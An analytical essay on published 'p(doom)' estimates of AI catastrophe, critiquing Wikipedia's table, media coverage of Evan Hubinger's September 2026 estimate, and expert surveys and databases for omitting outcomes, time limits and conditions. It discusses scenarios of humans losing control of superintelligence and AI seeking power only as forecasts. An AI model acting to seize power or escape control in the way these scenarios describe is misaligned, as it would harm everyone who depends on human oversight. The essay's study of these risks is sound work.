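A row counts as having an event definition only if it names an outcome more specific than "doom" or "catastrophe". Bengio's footnote quotes him on the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which doesn't qualify. The decade it mentions is the period for human-level AI to arrive, not for the catastrophe. Including him would raise the total from seven to eight. Hinton's labels show whether he was allowing for other people's opinions, but not what he was estimating. The other 32 rows give a percentage for an unspecified outcome at an unspecified time.

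One of the most detailed rows belongs to 15, the engineer who founded 15.ai, a website that generates speech in the voices of fictional characters. On 9 September 2026, 15 posted a p(doom) of less than 1 percent on X. The next day, 15 wrote that this was the probability of humans being extinct by 2100 because of AI, and that it was low because people would always find ways to intervene. The rows for the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no outcome, deadline or expected response.

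Three people in the table have the same range, 5 to 50 percent, but it means different things for at least two of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's range depends on "the definition of doom", according to his footnote, and includes every scenario where humans doom themselves and AI helps to cause it. He could be fairly sure of his estimate under each definition. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had one outcome in mind and was unsure how likely it was. The third range, from Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, has no footnote.

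A footnote can also end up attached to the wrong number. In 2025 the row for Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.9 percent, with a note that this was for the next 100 years. Editors later extended the figure to "99.9%–99.999999%" by adding his post on X, which mentions no period, and kept the note. If the risk is constant, 99.9 percent over a century is about 6.7 percent a year, while 99.999999 percent is about 17 percent a year. The row therefore shows a more extreme estimate than the one he posted.

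### What the dates are dates of

Copies of the page from March 2026 have no date column. Editors added one later that year, apparently by copying dates from the references. A Wikipedia reference often gives both the date of the source and the date an editor retrieved it, and editors sometimes put the retrieval date in the table by mistake.

| Person | Date in the row | What happened that day | When the person gave the figure |
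|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 19 June 2024 | an editor retrieved a New Yorker article | by 11 March 2024, the article's date |
| Shane Legg | 23 May 2025 | an editor retrieved an interview | 2011 |
| Benjamin Mann, cofounder of Anthropic | 22 July 2025 | an editor retrieved a podcast episode | by 20 July 2025, the episode's date |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 8 October 2023 | ABC News ran an article about his estimates | by March 2020 |
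| Jan Leike | 12 July 2023 | nothing relevant | after 18 July 2023 |

Mann's date is off by two days, which hardly matters, but Legg's is off by fourteen years. The rows for Christiano and LeCun have the dates of news articles, and Amodei's has the date of a later statement, so at least eight of the 30 dated rows don't show the date the person gave the estimate.

Leike's date comes from a mistake in the page's reference list, which swaps the day and month of the Fast Company explainer cited in his row, dating it to 12 July 2023 instead of 7 December. The mistake is easy to miss because 12 July is close to the date of the interview in which Leike accepted Rob Wiblin's range of 10 to 90 percent. But Wiblin (2023), in *I'm interviewing Jan Leike, co-lead of OpenAI's new Superalignment project*, was still asking readers for questions on 18 July, and the 80,000 Hours transcript shows him putting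 listeners' questions to Leike, so the interview can't have taken place on 12 July.

The rows for Booch, Hendrycks, Newton and Yudkowsky are based on the same Fast Company article. Booch's and Hendrycks's rows have the correct date, 7 December, while Newton's and Yudkowsky's have none. The article is listed with a wrong date elsewhere.

Some of the nine blanks would be easy to fill. The reference for Yampolskiy's post gives its date, 12 March 2024, although his row would need a second date for the 99.9 percent. The newspaper article cited in Khan's row came out almost four weeks after she spoke, so a blank is arguably better than the article's date.

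### Shane Legg's answer from 2011

Legg's figure comes from an email interview with Alexander Kruel, who was collecting experts' views on AI risk for the *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. Kruel's standard email told the experts that he was not a journalist and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". The page about the series at one point described it as "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out", but somebody later removed those words.

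Kruel asked Legg how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between this happening within a year of something like human-level AI and within a million years. He gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year.

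His answer gave the probability of human extinction within a year of human-level AI, and the question added the condition that somebody builds the AI badly. The table omits the outcome, the time limit and the condition. Without the time limit, his words suggest a much higher number, because he thought extinction probable in the long run.

Legg also gave Kruel his timeline, which assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. If he had been certain that people would build it badly, his probability of extinction by about 2029 would have been between

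0.5 × 5% = 2.5% and 0.5 × 50% = 25%

Both numbers would halve if he had given people an even chance of building it well and had seen no danger in it when built well. None of these figures matches the 5 to 50 percent in the table, although all of them follow from what he told Kruel.

Legg gave this estimate three years before Google bought DeepMind, when nothing like today's systems existed. But the row dates it to May 2025 and describes him as "Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind", so a reader would assume that one of Google's most senior researchers had looked at the AI of 2025 and still couldn't narrow the risk further. He may now have a narrower range, or a different one altogether.

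In an improved version of his list of questions, Kruel asks for the probability of human extinction within 100 years, given that somebody creates AI that can modify itself and isn't provably safe. He specifies an outcome, a period and a condition, while most of the professional interviewers who elicited the table's estimates did not specify all three.

### Toby Ord's one in ten

Ord's 10 percent comes from his book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. It is his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century from "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. He put the total risk from all causes at one in six. Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that he had to finish the text long before publication, so the estimate dates from about 2019. The table dates the estimate to October 2023, which makes it look like a response to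 ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Ord's figure fits the table unusually well because Wikipedia defines p(doom) as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes, which is what he estimated. But the row omits that his estimate covers a century. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers a decade, so at a constant rate it implies at least ten times as much risk a year as Ord's.

Ord also explained roughly how he reached the number. He started from experts' view that there was about an even chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If only such agents could cause the catastrophe, his probability of catastrophe once they exist was

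0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20

Someone who agreed with Ord about the danger but now thought such agents almost certain to arrive this century would answer about 20 percent. The date of Ord's estimate matters because half of his calculation depends on expectations about the technology, which have changed a great deal since 2019.

Wikipedia's source for Ord is an article by a data scientist who doubts the number. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), which first appeared in The Conversation, distinguishes calibration (whether probabilities have the right values) from discrimination (whether they put events in the right order). Calibration is easy to check for a weather forecaster, because it should rain on about one in six of the days when the forecast was one in six, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. The writer suggests treating Ord's numbers as a ranking,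 in which AI (one in ten) is above climate change (one in 1,000) and an asteroid strike (one in a million).

Ord meant his figures to show the right order of magnitude, so his 10 percent covers anything from about 3 to 30 percent. But his ranking compares different dangers as one person sees them. Wikipedia's table takes only the AI figure and lists it beside other people's estimates, where only the absolute value counts. Ord and the statistician Nate Silver, who is listed at 5 to 10 percent, could be equally worried but use numbers a little differently.

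### Who gets a row

A person seems to need some fame and a citable source to get a row in the table, but doesn't need expertise in AI. Wikipedia usually restricts lists of people to those notable enough for their own article. The source can be the person's own post, because Wikipedia generally accepts what people write about themselves.

The table therefore includes Destiny, a live streamer and political commentator, with an estimate of 5 percent. It also includes Roose and Newton, the podcast hosts who asked Khan for her estimate. It gives them the same space as Bengio. Most AI researchers aren't listed, since they aren't famous and nobody has published their p(doom).

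Editors have also removed people with relevant experience. The June 2025 version listed Eli Lifland at about 35 to 40 percent, describing him as a top competitive forecaster and a coauthor of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It also listed Paul Crowley, a computer scientist at Anthropic, at more than 80 percent. Editors had removed both by March 2026, presumably because they didn't think the two were well known enough, and have since added the streamer Destiny. A forecaster with a good record is surely a better guide to the risk than a streamer, but the choice makes sense if the table is meant to record what prominent people say, which is closer to an encyclopedia's job.

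Podcasts strongly influence who appears in the table. The rows for Destiny, David Duvenaud, Andrew Critch and Vitalik Buterin all cite Doom Debates, Liron Shapira's show about the risk of AI catastrophe. The table lists both Duvenaud and Critch at 85 percent.

### From 21 rows to 39

| Copy of the page | Rows | Rows with an outcome, period or condition | Rows at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
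| 16 June 2025 | 33 | 1 | 16 |
| August 2025 | 33 | 1 | 14 |
| March 2026 | 30 or 31 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 December 2026 | 39 | 7 | 13 |

The last column leaves out ranges that start below 50 percent, such as Leike's, and rows that give both Hinton's lower figure and his higher one.

In May 2025 Wikipedia's table was titled "Sample P(doom) values". Within a month it had been renamed "Notable P(doom) values" and had gained twelve rows, and the share of rows at 50 percent or more had risen from 29 to 48 percent. A reader who compared the two versions might have concluded that experts had become more alarmed that spring.

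The increase came from editing. Eight of the twelve new rows were at 50 percent or more, including those for the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Connor Leahy, both at 90 percent or above. Editors had also mistakenly raised Bengio's figure to 50 percent and left only the higher figure in Hinton's row. At the same time, they deleted a footnote to Hinton's row that gave a 30-year period and the condition that governments don't regulate AI strongly.

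One of the eight was Sam Altman, listed at ">50%" on the basis of a June 2016 CNN article. The article quoted him as having told a technology forum the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor evidently took "most likely" to mean more than half. The remark was a quip, and it was almost ten years old. By August, Mann's row had replaced Altman's on Wikipedia. Altman was later listed again, at ">0%", based on a new interview.

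The oddest entry was a negative probability. One March 2026 copy of Wikipedia has Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, at minus 60 to minus 50 percent. Another copy from the same month doesn't have the row, and it was absent again in December. Mijic had posted that his p(doom) was "negative 50%". No probability can be below zero, but a difference between two probabilities can. If somebody thinks humanity has a 70 percent chance of ruin without advanced AI and 20 percent with it, then AI changes the risk by

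20% − 70% = −50 percentage points

If Mijic meant that, the claim is coherent and important, because most p(doom) figures don't account for the dangers that AI might remove. But it measures something different from the other figures in the column, so editors were right to take it out.

### Why the spread isn't the field's opinion

The estimates in the table range from zero to 99.999999 percent. Experts disagree widely, but the table does not reliably show how many of them hold each view.

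The page's introduction cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, was within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. A rough calculation for the table gives a median of 20 percent and a mean of 36 percent. This calculation uses the middle of each range, the stated limit for figures such as ">80%", and Hinton's lower range. It leaves out Altman and Demis Hassabis because their entries, ">0%", have no usable value.

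The contrast between the table and the survey holds without using the middle of each range, which can misrepresent a person's view, as it does for Leike. At least half of the survey's respondents answered 5 percent or less. Only six of the table's 39 rows are entirely at or below 5 percent: those of the people listed as 15, Andreessen, Booch, Destiny, LeCun and Newton. LeCun is the only one of the six who has led a major AI laboratory's research.

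People who are worried about AI are more likely to publicise an estimate, and some of them are famous mainly for being worried. A list of public estimates can therefore make a field look more worried than it is. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk at 50 percent or more. If one in five of those 100 states an estimate in public, and one in 100 of the others does, a complete list has 20 high estimates and nine lower ones. More than two thirds of the list is then at 50 percent or above, compared with a tenth of the field.

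### Corrections and warnings

The table is easier to check than most of the lists that copy from it. All the errors above were found through its references or its older versions. Some references are very exact, such as the one for Destiny, which points to a fifteen-second stretch of the transcript.

Editors also correct mistakes, though often slowly. Bengio's 50 percent stayed in the table for at least nine months. The table also listed Holden Karnofsky at 50 percent, based on a Spectator article, until editors replaced the figure in autumn 2026 with the range from his own post and quoted the passage in a footnote. Seven rows state an outcome, a period or a condition, and editors added the footnotes for six of them after March 2026. From June 2025 to March 2026, the only such footnote was the one about Yampolskiy's 100 years.

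The warnings around the table have also improved. In May 2025, a single sentence under "Criticism" mentioned doubts about what people meant by doom, by when, and on what assumptions. By December 2026, the introduction included these doubts, and a paragraph below the table mentioned that academics and journalists have called p(doom) "unhelpful" as a measure of risk, along with the criticism that giving a number is a social signal.

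Columns for the outcome, the period and the condition would help readers more than a general warning, which doesn't explain what Newton meant by 5 percent. At first, 32 of the 39 rows would have all three columns blank, but editors could fill some of the blanks from sources they already cite. The interview with Legg gives all three, and the article about Ord gives the outcome and the century.

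## Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026 and the tables that followed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. His row in Wikipedia's table is one of only three with both an outcome and a time horizon. Within two weeks of the post, some writers had moved his deadline forward by about six years, while others had dropped it or listed his figure beside estimates that had no deadline.

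### Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He complained that their safety work could not stand up to the pressure on the people doing it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call that work fake.

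Later in the thread he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard them express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he told CNN the next day that the idea of AI making itself more intelligent scared him more than today's models did.

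Hubinger replied to the "end of the decade" post 83 minutes after it appeared. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks also agreed with Coxon, but wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which could come "in the next few years" (Axios). Marks described a broader outcome than Hubinger did, gave an earlier date, and did not state a percentage.

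Hubinger's estimate is more complete than most, but "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11 percent or 80. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger had previously put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80 percent.

He need not have changed his mind in between. An existential catastrophe can leave survivors, and it can happen after 2036. Suppose he still thinks there is an 80 percent chance of one eventually, that half of that risk falls within ten years, and that a third of such catastrophes would kill everybody. His answer to the narrower question would then be

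0.8 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 13%

A ranking could therefore put Hubinger level with Dan Hendrycks or below Lina Khan, depending on which of his statements its compiler had found.

### How many people saw it, and why

Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Zeteo's copies of the other posts show 24.1 million views for the one about the end of the decade and 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply, though one person can account for several views. The reply got more views than the post it answered, perhaps because of the number it gave, but it probably mattered as much that Hubinger still worked for the company.

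Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's audience with the 6.1 million views of Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma got about a million views in two days when he left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference. The public had turned against data centres that spring, and by September 77 percent of respondents in one poll were worried about electricity prices. Nathan Lambert gave the simpler explanation that fear sells in his newsletter, Interconnects.

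Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so Coxon's very large audience isn't evidence that he was right or wrong.

### From "the next decade" to 2030

Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, was a little over four years away, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" ran to September 2036. The following morning, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That timeframe was accurate for Coxon and arguably for Marks, but not for Hubinger.

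A week later, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's post accurately in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, in the newsletter Not-Ship, but then restated it as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The Irish Times used the same date in the headline of a 21 September column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), about whether it was still worth investing in a pension. Both writers probably took the percentage from Hubinger and the date from Coxon.

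The earlier date makes the claim more than twice as alarming. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years gives a chance by the end of 2030 of

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) = 4.4%

while a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over ten years.

Hubinger didn't say 2030, but readers of the Irish Times headline had no way to know that. He may expect most of the danger to come early, in which case "by 2030" could be close to his view. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 15 percent over three years.

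Other outlets changed different parts of the statement. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits the time frame and combines Hubinger's two sentences. Taken literally, it gives the probability that AI is able to kill everyone, not that it will. Someone might be 99 percent sure that AI could do it and think it only 1 percent likely to happen. McGreevy's (2026) Fox Business headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, included the outcome and the decade at about the same length, so lack of space does not justify CBS's wording.

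*Shut It Down*, from South Africa's Briefly News, kept the reference to the decade but described Hubinger as a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. The mistake matters because Hubinger was admitting that his current employer had no plan, which is harder than criticising a former one. It also hides his financial interest in the company, which sceptics would want to know about.

### Beside Hinton, Musk and Amodei

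Several articles set Hubinger's estimate beside those of better-known people. They did not agree on what those people had said.

| Round-up | Geoffrey Hinton | Elon Musk | Dario Amodei | Also listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, explainer of 9 September | 10–20% | around 20% | 10–25%, "a catastrophic outcome" | Yampolskiy, LeCun |
| Axios, later that week | 10–20%, human extinction | "as high as 20%" | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | none |
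| Shendruk, 16 September | not listed | 10–30% | 10–25% | Altman, Hendrycks, Yudkowsky |
| Wright, 16 September | not listed | not listed | 10–25% | Shear, Kokotajlo |

Axios printed two versions of Amodei's figure in one week, each matching what he had said on a different occasion. The later article listed Hubinger's 10 percent alongside figures from Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Hubinger's looks like the lowest, and readers could easily have concluded that he was the least worried of the four, but his is the only figure with a deadline.

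Lichtenberg's article makes a different kind of mistake by including Hinton's 10 to 20 percent among his statements on leaving Google in May 2023. The METR recording in which he explained that range came more than a year later.

All five figures in Shendruk's table match figures Wikipedia has listed, including a range for Musk that Wikipedia's editors have since corrected. She dates none of them, although Hendrycks's was almost three years old. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, so her table presents Amodei's estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe as an estimate for extinction.

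She then argues that the values are "all over the place" because people made them up. Some of the spread in her table comes from leaving out what each person was estimating. Restoring the definitions wouldn't eliminate the spread, since Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about whether people will survive, but without them readers can't tell how much of it reflects real disagreement.

The same article has a much better graphic than the table. Shendruk charts the results of a 2022 forecasting exercise, and her caption gives both the outcome (extinction caused by AI) and the deadline (2100).

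Axios' explainer includes a bar chart by its reporter Herb Scribner, using data from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It shows experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. Dangerous AI capabilities rank highest, at 21.5 percent, and false information lowest, at 12.8 percent. The image's filename has a July date, so Axios probably made the chart for an earlier story. Because the article is about how AI could kill everyone, a hurried reader might take 21.5 percent as the chance of extinction by 2030. But the chart also covers catastrophic harm from false information, so the term presumably includes harm short of extinction.

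According to Briefly News, much of the reaction to Hubinger's words came from a clip that CBS Evening News posted on TikTok. The clip drew hundreds of thousands of responses.

The most faithful image may be a plain screenshot of Hubinger's post, like the one the software engineer Jake Gold used to illustrate his criticism of it. The screenshot shows that Hubinger was speaking and gives the outcome and the period in his own words.

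### Borrowed authority

Gold's main criticism in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) is that when the "alignment science lead" of an AI company says 10 percent, people assume it is an expert estimate of the kind epidemiologists gave during the COVID pandemic. But epidemiologists had previous outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to draw on. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019, and that neither he nor Coxon has broad experience of infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail.

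Shendruk similarly criticizes the figure as "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that readers have to trust the speaker's reputation because there is no method to check.

Both are right that nobody calculated the 10 percent, but Hubinger didn't claim to have calculated it. He wrote "I personally think", and journalists supplied much of the false precision. Axios wrote that researchers "calculate" the risk of extinction, and Briefly News called his open-ended figure "a precise probability". *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) states in its subtitle that AI's builders "have already calculated the odds", and it refers to confirmations of "Coxon's estimate", although Coxon hadn't given one.

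Gold recommends a response by Bryan Cantrill, another software engineer, who asked how AI would kill everyone. Coxon had mentioned biological weapons that could cause extinction and attacks on critical infrastructure, but didn't explain further. Cantrill objected that Coxon was not an expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. He thinks people who understand language models get credit for understanding quite different systems.

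Splitting the estimate into steps shows where this objection is strong. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 70 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 50 percent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 30 percent chance that everyone dies if they do:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%

Hubinger's work is directly relevant to the second number and somewhat relevant to the first. He learns little from it about the third, which depends on biology, infrastructure and how hard it is to kill people in remote places. If experts in those subjects persuaded him that the third number was 3 percent, the total would fall to about 1 percent. Cantrill's objection could therefore lower the total by a factor of ten.

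Even then, the first two steps leave a 35 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence, and that is the part Hubinger is best placed to judge. Someone who trusted him only on that part would still have good reason to worry.

The lack of experts on extinction also weakens the case of people who are sure the risk is tiny. If Coxon can't say that engineered diseases might kill everybody, a software engineer can't rule it out either. Gold's point about youth doesn't apply to Hinton, who has studied neural networks for decades and called 10 percent "not unreasonable" on Newsnight. Zeteo strengthened this to "a reasonable estimate" and left out his remark that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate.

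### Whether there is any evidence behind the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, go further than Gold. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they argue that people who forecast extinction from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's".

One reply is that people inside the companies have special knowledge because they work with models the public hasn't seen. Axios' reporters thought it would be "reckless" to ignore them for that reason, even while admitting that the warnings were impossible to check. This is a fair argument for listening to Hubinger about how fast AI is improving and how well Anthropic can control it. But it doesn't justify a figure of 10 percent, and outsiders have to take the knowledge on trust.

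Fortune (2026) reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that somebody could correct. That is a better complaint than the one about percentages, since he could have answered it. Regulators would have learned more from an account of a particular failed test than from any probability, though he may not have been free to publish one.

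A second reply is possible even if everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about evidence is right. If nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is low. Governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI development, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the restrictions wouldn't help. That decision involves a guess about the risk even if nobody writes down a number, and an unstated guess is harder to criticise.

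Gold partly concedes this. He accepts that such probabilities can help people compare beliefs and revise them as they learn more, but he objects to announcing the probabilities to a public that will mistake them for measurements. A speaker could meet most of that objection by adding a sentence such as "this is a guess, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of five".

### What the number is for

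Harford asks what these forecasts are supposed to achieve. He tells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large mainframe maker. They carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping the company.

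A p(doom) has the same weakness. A government can't use "more than 10 percent" to decide whether to guard laboratories that synthesise DNA, inspect data centres or negotiate with China. But Hubinger also wrote in his post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and a legislator can act on that. The number helped draw attention to that statement. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

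Harford and Shendruk both worry that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers. Shendruk points to more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database, including a scam in which an 86-year-old woman lost nearly a million dollars. The worry is reasonable because attention is limited, but concern about present harms may also help an extinction warning spread. If Lichtenberg is right, this happened in September, when anger about data centres and electricity bills made people readier to listen to Coxon.

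Others suspect that the only purpose was to get attention. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who had already accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling", titled his response to Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title presents a forecast about AI in general as a threat by one company. Wright suspects that company leaders use p(doom) to make superintelligence seem inevitable and themselves indispensable.

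That theory does not fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The theory is harder to rule out for people who stayed. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. He is probably sincere, but he has not had to make that choice.

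The best defence of Hubinger's number is that it is more informative than the alternatives. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with a chance of one in two or one in a million. Axios' explainer reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction within a decade, which almost anyone could accept, including people who think Hubinger is badly wrong. Those people would reject his ">10%", so readers can see what he believes and critics have a definite claim to attack.

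The period also helps, but only a little. Suppose one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, and everyone is still alive in 2036. The first gave survival a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so the outcome favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally would then give the second a 52 percent chance of having been right.

Declining to give a number can also hide how worried someone is. According to Wright, Sam Altman has said he has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". Few people would expect an exact number, and "more than 10 percent" isn't one. If Coxon is right that executives soften their language for the press, outsiders can't tell whether a vague answer reflects honest uncertainty or conceals fear.

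Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his probabilities for "literal extinction", but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes. People don't usually call an outcome lucky if they think it more likely than not, so Wolfe seems to put the chance of some bad outcome above 50 percent, though he was writing about everything that could go badly, not only extinction. He gave no percentage that a table of p(doom) values could list.

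## Databases, surveys and charts that keep the definitions

Tables of p(doom) figures usually lack a column for the deadline of each estimate, which may be one reason writers have left out Hubinger's. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a page on the research group's wiki, by contrast has a column for what each person was estimating, along with the name, year, probability and source. A final column shows whether the number is the person's latest best guess.

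The table has 25 rows for 15 people. Three of the rows belong to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher:

| Year | What Shah estimated | Probability | Most recent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI does not go well, without extra safety work by people focused on the long-term future | 10% | No |
| 2020 | existential risk from AI | 5% | Yes |
| 2021 | human extinction, "if literally no one tries to address problems with AI" | 33–70% | No |

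The second column shows that Shah's estimates assumed different amounts of effort to prevent the danger. In a list of only names and percentages, he would seem to have halved his estimate and then raised it to as much as 70 percent within a year. The last column marks the 2020 row as the most recent, although the 2021 row is newer, because AI Impacts also uses that column to rule out conditional estimates.

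The table also shows that Scott Aaronson's two seemingly contradictory estimates cover different outcomes. Wikipedia lists 5 to 50 percent for all scenarios combined in which humans doom themselves and AI contributes. AI Impacts lists 2 percent, from 2023, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction.

Listing the outcome in its own column doesn't make a vague outcome clear. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, put the chance that AI causes "a significant risk of harm" at 60 to 70 percent with no safety work, 30 to 40 percent with a middling amount and 10 to 20 percent in the best case. Yudkowsky and Soares would like everyone to split their estimates in a similar way. But Gleave's figures are probabilities of a risk, and nobody could say afterwards whether that risk had existed.

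### Estimates taken apart

Below the table, AI Impacts breaks two estimates into parts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that can plan and act strategically:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 5.1%

The first three are the chances that such systems become possible and affordable, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. The last three are the chances that some of the systems seek power and do enormous damage, that this permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

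Nate Soares used the same model and got 77 percent. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so Soares must have put every step at 77 percent or more. He and Carlsmith therefore disagreed most about the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40 percent, which readers can't learn from a list that gives only the totals, 5 and 77 percent.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford added up the probabilities of separate scenarios, and his bad ones total 25.2 percent. Seven of those percentage points are for worlds where AI broadly shares human values but people use it to do terrible harm to animals or digital minds. Someone worried only about human survival would exclude those seven points. Wildeford later lowered his total to 22 percent, but the cited source is a "Slack channel & private conversation", which outsiders can't check.

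AI Impacts calls the page a very incomplete early draft and last edited it in December 2023. The page marks Paul Christiano's 2019 estimate as his most recent, although he had published his much fuller post seven months before that edit. It covers only people who work on AI safety, so it has the same bias towards worried people as the ranked lists.

AI Impacts took much of its material from a spreadsheet that Michael Aird created in 2020 while working with the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird called it a "living document" and asked readers to tell him where he had misinterpreted an estimate or left out context. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Aird combined estimates from elsewhere with a literature review that three researchers had compiled between 2017 and 2020. Anyone can suggest additions, but Aird reviews them, so the spreadsheet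 depends heavily on his time.

Aird also published a spreadsheet to help people make their own estimates. Someone who fills it in before opening the database can record an independent impression, which is difficult after reading a ranking.

### The same question for everyone

Survey organisers put the same question to people they choose, so the answers don't depend on who appeared on a podcast. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and included a question on how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered that question.

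The mean of 14.4 percent that Wikipedia cites comes from a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, which also had a median of 5 percent. The time limit made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because most respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or because many didn't think much about the period.

Other changes in wording had larger effects. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so this narrower question should have produced a lower number than the broader one. People may find a catastrophe easier to believe in when they are told how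 it would happen.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, gives a more extreme example from the same survey. Researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later than for machines that outperform people at every task, though the two milestones sound almost the same.

The newest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024, is "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers" (Grace and colleagues, 2026). Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a page of charts about AI's possible futures, reports the survey's median as 10 percent, double the 2023 figure, for a question with no date. The question was probably the same as before, since *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) explains that earlier rounds used nearly identical questions.

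A small change of opinion can double a median, because people tend to estimate such probabilities in round numbers. Suppose that 52 of 100 researchers answer 5 percent and 48 answer 10, so the median is 5. If three of them move from 5 to 10, the median doubles, while the mean rises only from 7.4 to 7.55. The researchers surveyed may have become much more worried, but the two medians alone don't establish that. Their answers are also two years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

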